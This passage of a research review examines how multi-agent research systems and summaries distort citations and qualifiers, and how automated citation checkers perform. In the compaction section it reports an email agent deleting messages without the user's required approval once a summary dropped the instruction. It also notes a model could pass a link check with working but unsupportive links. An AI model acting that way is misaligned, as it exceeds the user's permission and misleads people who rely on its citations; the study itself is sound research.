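| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
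| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, one page at a time | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, who drafts the chapters | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, one page at a time | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

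Agents that summarised one page at a time made far fewer mistakes than AI-Q, which summarised several at once. The gap between 0.9% and 62.0% is too large to be explained by the judge's errors, but the agents differed in more than the number of pages. A different model wrote AI-Q's summaries, which came from Tavily, a commercial search service that writes one answer from the top three results. MS-Agent also copied pages of under 2,000 characters instead of summarising them, which may have lowered its error rate.

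TrajectoryKit is a better comparison because it used the same small model throughout. Its error rate rose from 14.9% for single pages to 50.0% for research notes and 92.5% for final reports. The model's weakness alone can't explain that rise, but the later agents also had harder jobs, such as running searches and writing long texts.

Model size also matters. TrajectoryKit and MS-Agent both summarised single pages, but TrajectoryKit's error rate was about 16 times as high. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on briefs of twelve invented facts six times, with each model seeing only the previous message. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended 18 to 37 percentage points lower, depending on the format. Passing information on therefore need not corrupt it if the model is capable and has to keep everything. But a research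 agent also has to decide what to leave out and how to combine sources that may disagree.

Many of the mistakes in the table concern citations rather than content. Only 31% of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator were hallucinations, compared with 79% for its researcher, so about 10% of the orchestrator's sentences and 56% of the researcher's contained something their inputs did not support. None of the MS-Agent orchestrator's mistakes were hallucinations.

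AI-Q's 62.0%, however, should consist almost entirely of unsupported content. The method automatically attributes a searcher's summary to the pages it was based on, so few citations should be missing.

### How errors reached the report

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's figure was low partly because of a formatting fault that sometimes made its reports cite a note's internal code, such as "02e74b", which means nothing to a reader.

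The tracing method attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator's error rate was less than half the researcher's. The order of the checks exaggerates this share. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator without examining the researcher's note.

Some errors did pass through several agents. In one case, AI-Q's searcher summarised pages about a new US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon, and added a commitment to put tracking data into shared databases that none of the pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the commitment and attached the pages' addresses. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's note accurately, so the report cited real articles for an unsupported claim.

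In another case, a researcher invented a feature for scheduling changes in computing capacity on Google's cloud and included commands for using it. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduled limits and cited Google's documentation. It kept the gist of the note but left out the invented commands, so the claim was harder to recognise as false.

Handing over notes can also change how firm a statement is. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a workflow where the record still mentioned a missing approval but no longer made clear that someone had to obtain it before sending. By contrast, Belem and colleagues found that as models repeatedly paraphrased medical findings, a growing number of the claims became more certain than the originals.

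### Replacing the notes with snippets

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes to AI-Q separately, on 50 tasks. One removed the researchers' notes and left the orchestrator only raw snippets from the pages they cited. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. The table also shows citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. The figures after ± are standard errors.

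| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

The gains in recall, which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial, are not much larger than the standard errors. If the first two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, compared with a gain of 5.2. The gain in precision from using snippets is more convincing, at 6.5 points with a standard error of about 3.6. All versions had the same tasks, so comparing them task by task might give a clearer answer. The overall quality score of the reports barely changed.

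The snippet repair took away the researcher's version and left the orchestrator with the raw snippets, which AI-Q had already been attaching to the end of each note. In fuzzy-trace theory, this is closer to removing a misleading gist than to restoring a verbatim trace, so it is not quite a test of the third prediction, that people can reject lures when they recover the original wording.

The other repair also restored no wording, yet it improved recall by about as much. It mostly fixed missing citations, and uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Better citation recall is therefore weak evidence that a system understands its sources better. A more direct test would count only hallucinations before and after adding snippets to notes that had none.

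### Original conversations and extracted notes

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) kept the models and the search method fixed and changed only what the system stored about long conversations. One version stored the original text in short pieces. The other stored notes that a model had extracted, such as facts, decisions and events. GPT-4o then answered questions using whatever the search found.

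GPT-4o answered 43.9% of 699 questions correctly on one benchmark when given the original text, and 28.0% when given the notes. On a second benchmark, it answered 67.4% correctly with the original text and 45.4% with the notes. When Claude models extracted the notes and answered the questions, the gap on the first benchmark was 20.7 points, so the result does not depend on one company's models.

An's opening example is the instruction "Please use type hints everywhere", where type hints are labels in program code that show what kind of data something holds. A summary says that the user prefers type hints and omits "everywhere". In a test with invented conversations, a system that relied on summaries gave the exact answer to 14.0% of questions about such details, compared with 91.0% for one that retrieved the original wording.

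Exact-match scoring favours the original wording, but the summaries scored only 19.0% even when near matches counted. Extracted notes scored 93.0% on the same test because each note quoted the conversation. Short notes can evidently preserve the limits of an instruction if they quote it.

The original text also gave GPT-4o more to read, which could explain part of the gap on the real benchmarks, but giving it more notes raised its score only from 28.0% to 29.2%. In another comparison, An stored single original sentences, which are about as short as notes. With equal amounts of text, these beat the notes by 5.7 points but remained 6.6 points behind the longer pieces, so the words around a sentence helped as well.

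When An deleted words at random from the stored text, accuracy fell from 43.9% with every word present to 9.0% when only a fifth remained. This shows that losing text causes errors, but deleting words removes information as well as exact wording. The extracted notes had the same problem, because some left out the answer. To isolate the effect of exact wording, a researcher would need a third version that paraphrased the conversation and kept all its information. If accuracy was as high with this version as with the original, accuracy would depend on the information rather than the exact wording.

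*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses the same four-billion-parameter model throughout, so model size can't explain the differences in its results. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of its cited claims that the sources supported rose from 45% to 58%, according to an automated judge. Both versions contained the sources' exact wording, so the gain came from seeing more of each source.

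One of An's results goes against the third prediction. On 446 questions whose answers were not in the conversations, the system refused 15.0% of the time when it used notes but only 6.5% when it used the original text. These questions work like lures, and the original wording should have made them easier to reject. Instead, the search found a passage that resembled the question, and the model answered from it. The system that searched long documents for relevant pages had the same weakness with unanswerable questions.

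### Instructions lost in a summary

Agents also work from notes after *compaction*, which replaces the earlier text with a summary when a task outgrows the context window. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

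The researchers then repeated the instruction in the user's next message, keeping the model, summary and mailbox the same. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is the clearest support here for the third prediction, because only the restored instruction changed. But its position in the latest message may have helped, and the researchers did not compare the original words with a paraphrase. They also measured the agent's actions rather than its reports of what the user had said. In the remaining 13 sessions, the agent broke the instruction even though it was in its context window.

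Compaction drops some kinds of information more than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined summaries from 44 real programming sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. Citations of Porter and Jick similarly left out the limits on the original finding.

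Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. If so, the model selects what to write down while the full text is still available, rather than gradually losing verbatim memory. Models also differed greatly. In another test, each summary should have kept three rules against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

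Salle and colleagues had the system write the full history to a file before each compaction and tell the agent where to find it, but no model scored clearly better on any of three benchmarks. This counts only slightly against the third prediction, because most of what the agents needed was already in their working files. The original wording could help only if the agents opened the saved history, and an agent has little reason to look there for a rule that its summary leaves out.

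## Checking citations by machine

Before anyone reads a report, software can check whether each cited source exists, whether quotations appear in the source, and whether the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models' links nearly always worked, but that the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts. Scope errors misreport real sources, so checking that a source exists doesn't catch them. Checking support can catch some, but it usually relies on another language model, which also makes mistakes.

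### Does the source exist?

An existence check searches databases of published work for a reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers this way. Two academic databases had matching titles for 95.1% of the references. For the rest, the researchers used a language model to remove items that probably weren't academic works and to correct badly extracted titles. They then searched Google Scholar for the references that were still unmatched.

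Some references had no match even before ChatGPT existed, because of formatting faults and gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues counted only the increase over that earlier rate. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

This method gives a total without showing which references are false, and it may miss fake references that spread from paper to paper. The researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it. But Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that nobody can find except in other papers' references.

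Checking a single paper's references is harder. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as an incorrect title or the wrong authors. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the 33. False alarms matter more when invented references are rare. If 4 in 1,000 references were invented, about the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for the preprint server arXiv, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would flag all or nearly all of the 4 and about 505 real ones.

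False alarms have also distorted research on the problem. An audit of 50 survey papers about AI classified 939 citations as phantoms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined the same papers and found that none of the 939 was a fabricated reference and that the audit's software had caused most of the false alarms. It did find 13 fabricated references among 9,012. Nine of these combined invented authors with the subject of a real work, and an automatic comparison of author names caught only two of them.

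Web links need a different check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and research agents and found that 5% to 18% didn't work, depending on the system. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, and counted the link as hallucinated if there was no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all links were hallucinated. They call these figures lower bounds, but the figures could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated.

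Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs these tests so that a model can replace bad links before it finishes an answer. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links and 0.5% of Gemini's were hallucinated. These failure and hallucination rates can't both be right, because every hallucinated link is by definition a failed link.

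The improvement is large either way. But urlhealth doesn't check the pages' content, so a model can pass the test by replacing an invented link with a working one to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### Does the quotation appear in the source?

Ordinary software can check whether a quotation appears in a source without using a language model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to back every claim with a quotation from a named section. The software accepted exact copies, copies that differed only in minor details such as capitalization, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. A language model then judged whether the accepted quotations fully supported the claims.

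Sometimes the quotation was too short to support the claim, but the missing support was elsewhere in the text the model had read. The last column of the table also counts those claims as supported.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported by the quotation or other text the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
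| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Most of the other claims included a detail that was missing from the quotation. One answer advised a patient to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended aspirin without giving a starting date. Far fewer claims, 49 of the 645 with genuine quotations, overstated the strength or scope of the guideline.

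A model can avoid copying errors by returning a pointer instead of a quotation. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), software numbers every sentence of the source, and the model returns the numbers of the relevant sentences along with a summary. The software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence and looks up the original text for the rest. Onweller and colleagues mention a similar feature from Anthropic that returns character positions in the source. Pointers prevent the model from inventing a quotation, but it can still choose the wrong sentence.

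Genuine quotations can also mislead. The heading of Porter and Jick's letter, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", would pass an exact-match check. It would appear to support the broad claim that most later articles made, because the restrictions are in the text below it.

### Citation recall and precision

To run an entailment check, researchers usually give a passage and a claim to a language model and ask whether the passage supports the claim. They then use the verdicts to calculate citation recall and citation precision. Among claims that need a citation, recall is the share that their cited sources fully support. Precision is the share of citations that at least partly support their claim.

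Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a citation. Eight of them have citations, 12 in total. The cited sources fully support six of the claims, and nine of the 12 citations support at least part of the claim they accompany.

- Citation recall is 6 / 10 = 60%.
- Citation precision is 9 / 12 = 75%.

A system can raise its recall by adding more citations to every claim, but this tends to lower its precision. Citing sources only for the easiest claims can raise its precision but lowers its recall.

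Studies define recall differently. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) measures support only for sentences that have a citation, and separately reports coverage, the share of sentences with citations. Under this definition, if every sentence in the example made one claim, coverage would be 80% and recall would rise from 60% to 75%.

If a claim about all patients cited Porter and Jick's letter, this scope error would lower the recall score because the letter covers only hospital patients. The citation could still count towards precision because the letter supports part of the claim.

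### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. Their software divides each report into sentences, without using a language model, and matches each sentence to the links that follow it. If several sentences come before a link, all of them count as citing that page. The system then makes three checks:

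1. It tests whether the link opens.
2. A language model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
3. A language model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the model is uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
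|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links and some of the most relevant pages, but the pages supported the cited claims in fewer than half of its citations. A reader who only checked whether a few links looked right would learn little about the report's accuracy.

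The exact percentages are less certain than the gap between the columns. The paper describes 130 questions, but the shares that produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions and can't come from 130. Matching a link to all the sentences before it can also penalise a paragraph with one link at the end, because an opening remark that needed no source would count as a failed citation if the linked page didn't mention it.

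When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%.

They think the models had too much information to combine accurately. Their method may also contribute to the fall, because it checks each sentence against one page at a time. If a sentence takes a date from one page and a price from another and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations can fail. Reports based on more searches probably contain more sentences like this.

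*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, which compares each statement in a medical answer with the sources cited for it. The 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, reports that SourceCheckup's GPT-4 judge agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. In answers by GPT-4 with retrieval, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

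Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement.

### Citations attached after the answer

A cited source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to write the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes the answer, and then cites a document that agrees. An entailment check would correctly accept this citation, because the document supports the claim. But a model that works this way may also cite a document that merely mentions Berlin.

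In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from one sentence of the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly stated that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

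In the three Wikipedia-based question sets, the citation moved to the planted passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful. Their test measures how often planted words attract a citation, so the share of ordinary citations that the model adds afterwards could be higher or lower.

The study also compared three research agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and one slightly more often. The comparison could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so this kind of training probably doesn't improve citations much, if at all.

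The test also varied how similar the sources were, which few studies of models have done. When the researchers planted the words in a passage taken from a different question, the citation moved for 91 of the 1,123 claims, or 8.1% instead of 12.9%. This fits the fourth of the five predictions, that people confuse similar sources more than dissimilar ones. But in both cases the citation moved because of the copied wording, whereas errors based on gist should depend on meaning.

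### Tracing a claim through several steps

When a model summarises summaries, checking the final text against the original can show that a claim is wrong but not where the error began. VeriTrail works backwards from the final text. It selects sentences relevant to the claim from the input to the last step, and a language model judges whether they support it. It repeats this check one step further back each time, until it reaches the original source or the claim fails a set number of checks in a row.

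Suppose a chapter summary correctly reports that a character left town, but a summary of several chapters changes this to "fled the police", and the final summary repeats it. VeriTrail traces the claim backwards from the final summary. The summary of several chapters supports the claim but the chapter summary doesn't, so the error began in the summary of several chapters. Hirsch and colleagues' method for research agents also works backwards, but it counts a dropped citation as an error even when the claim is right, whereas VeriTrail checks only whether the earlier text supports the claim.

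Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. When VeriTrail stopped at the first failure, it caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims, but only 44.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. When it required three failures in a row, it caught 70.8% of the unsupported claims, and 75.6% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. On answers drawn from 1,479 news articles, the three-failure rule caught only 55.9% of the unsupported claims.

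### Do checkers notice missing qualifiers?

Most unsupported claims in these tests contain details that the source lacks. A checker might catch those and still miss a scope error, where every detail is in the source but the claim is broader than the source supports. Two studies from 2026 tested whether checkers miss scope errors.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, paired each of 198 passages with a sound claim and a slightly stronger one. In one passage, a person with Ebola typically infects between 1.5 and 2.0 others, while in the stronger claim the number is 2.0. In another example, a trial in children becomes a finding about patients in general. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the claims and should have scored the sound one higher.

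When the researchers asked whether the passage supported the claim, the judges failed to prefer the sound version in 47.2% of pairs. When they asked whether the claim was stronger than the passage allowed, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. Giving the judges a list of the kinds of exaggeration to look for didn't reduce it further.

The test counted ties as failures, and the judges could choose only a few grades, so a judge that detected a small exaggeration might still have failed by giving both claims the same grade. The researchers also selected passages with clear limits, so the rates don't show how often checkers fail on ordinary reports. But the judges had the exact wording of each passage in their context windows, so lost wording is a poor explanation for their errors, as it was for the broad summaries of abstracts.

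Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to claims and tested whether seven models changed their verdicts. Three people first judged the edits without knowing which version was the original. The study kept only the edits that at least two of them thought took the claim further beyond its evidence.

| Change to the claim | Judges changed their verdict |
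|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| One observation stated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Changes of style or order only | 5.5% |

The errors in citations of Porter and Jick resemble edits that remove a condition or widen the population, and on average the judges missed well over half of such edits. They missed an even larger share of the edits that removed a hedge, changing "may" to "does" so that a possibility sounds like a result. The seven judges were mostly small, cheap models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, noticed 56.1% of all edits.

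Human readers didn't count every edit as an exaggeration either. When an edit turned one observation into a general fact, most readers thought the new version claimed more in only 26 of 45 cases. These edits resemble the changes of tense that made up much of the overgeneralisation in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so the result supports the view that many of those changes were harmless.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation for Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy made summaries broader. They say that pressure to be accurate affects the breadth and the certainty of claims in opposite ways, but their results section lists the experiment on this as not yet done.

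One of the seven judges, DeepSeek V4 Flash, detected only 24.5% of the edits. Zhang and colleagues used the same model to judge the quotations from medical guidelines, so the 49 overstated claims they found in Claude Opus 5's answers may be an undercount. However, the model's judgments closely matched those of two people on a sample of 70 cases from Zhang and colleagues' study.

Stricter rules could help. *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, divides a claim into parts and accepts it only if the evidence supports every central part. It is strict about claims that use words such as "all", "only" and "highest", because a single counterexample makes such a claim false. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which scores scientific overstatement, found that words such as "will", "guaranteed" and "completely" were more common in claims that were more overstated. Software can search for these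 words.

Wang and colleagues tried a simple program that lowered a claim's score if the claim dropped a limit stated in the passage, for example by replacing "may" with "will". The program failed on 23.2% of pairs, about the same as the language models with the better instructions. But they had designed it around the kinds of exaggeration in the test, and it can't detect a limit that the passage only implies.

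### Claims about a whole document

A single passage isn't enough to verify or refute some claims. If a model writes that a report mainly argues for higher taxes, a paragraph in favour of higher taxes is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it. The right verdict on that paragraph alone is "not enough evidence", which checkers are bad at giving. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in one fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

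The checker needs to see what the passage leaves out. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), checkers that saw only a tool's output accepted nearly every answer in a set of false answers about scope or completeness. When the researchers supplied the missing facts and asked whether each answer was correct, the checkers rejected them all.

A model can miss most unsupported claims even with the whole document in its context window. Metropolitansky and Larson gave two models entire books and asked them to check the claims from the summaries. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-4.1 mini caught 17.7%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

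A more reliable check would be to go through every passage and record any statement about the subject, along with the section heading. In the report from the section on legal tools, 6 of 300 passages mention flood insurance. If a model found 90% of the real mentions and wrongly reported a mention in 2% of the other passages, it would count about 11 passages, or 4% of the report. That is nearly twice the true number but still low enough to reject the claim that flood insurance is a main theme.

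Claims that a source never mentions something are harder to check this way. If the report never mentioned flood insurance, the same model would still flag about six passages, and would have only about a 0.2% chance of flagging none. Someone would have to read those passages to find that they were false alarms. If the report mentioned flood insurance once, the model would have a 10% chance of missing it.

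VeriTrail handles claims of absence poorly. It counts a claim as unsupported if it finds no relevant sentences, so it would usually reject a true statement that a book never mentions something.

Counting passages also can't identify a document's main argument, which may appear only once. The checker would need to compare the claim with the abstract and conclusion, then look for passages that limit or contradict it.

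The table shows what each check can catch. "Sometimes" means the checker has the necessary text but often misses the error. The last column describes what a whole-document check could do if it worked well, because none of these studies has tested one on such errors.

| Error | Source exists | Quotation matches | Passage supports claim | Whole-document check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source (not a scope error) | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
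| Real finding credited to the wrong paper | No | Yes, if the claim has a quotation | Usually | Yes |
| Wrong section named | No | Yes, if the software searches only that section | Only if the passage comes with its heading | Yes |
| Patient group or condition left out | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Hedge removed | No | No | Sometimes, but less often | Sometimes |
| Exception elsewhere in the document ignored | No | No | No | Yes |
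| Side remark presented as the main argument | No | No | No | Yes |
| False claim that the document never mentions something | No | No | No | Yes |

### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose a report makes 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A checker flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones.

- It flags 14 of the 20 wrong claims and misses 6.
- It flags 18 of the 180 sound claims.
- Of its 32 flags, 14 are right, or 44%.

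An editor who corrects the 14 errors reduces the share of wrong claims from 10% to 3%. The editor has to read the sources behind 32 claims instead of 200, and more than half of those 32 will turn out to be correct. If only 4 of the 200 claims had been wrong, the checker would have flagged about 22, only about 3 of them correctly.

A more sensitive checker misses fewer errors but raises more flags. With VeriTrail's rates on book summaries, the three-failure rule would raise about 21 flags on the same 200 claims and miss about 6 errors. Stopping at the first failure would raise about 48 flags and miss about 3 errors.

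The kinds of error that remain also matter. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong claims contain invented details and the other 10 are scope errors. If the checker catches every invented detail and 4 of the scope errors, it still catches 70% overall, but the 6 it misses are all scope errors. The corrected report would have genuine sources and accurate details, so a reader would have little reason to suspect the claims that go beyond their sources.

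If a second checker had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, adding it could reduce the missed errors from 6 to about 2, but false alarms would rise from 18 to about 34. Different models may well miss the same errors, though. All seven judges in Chen and colleagues' study were better at detecting that a claim had become broader than that it had become more certain, although for one the difference was tiny.
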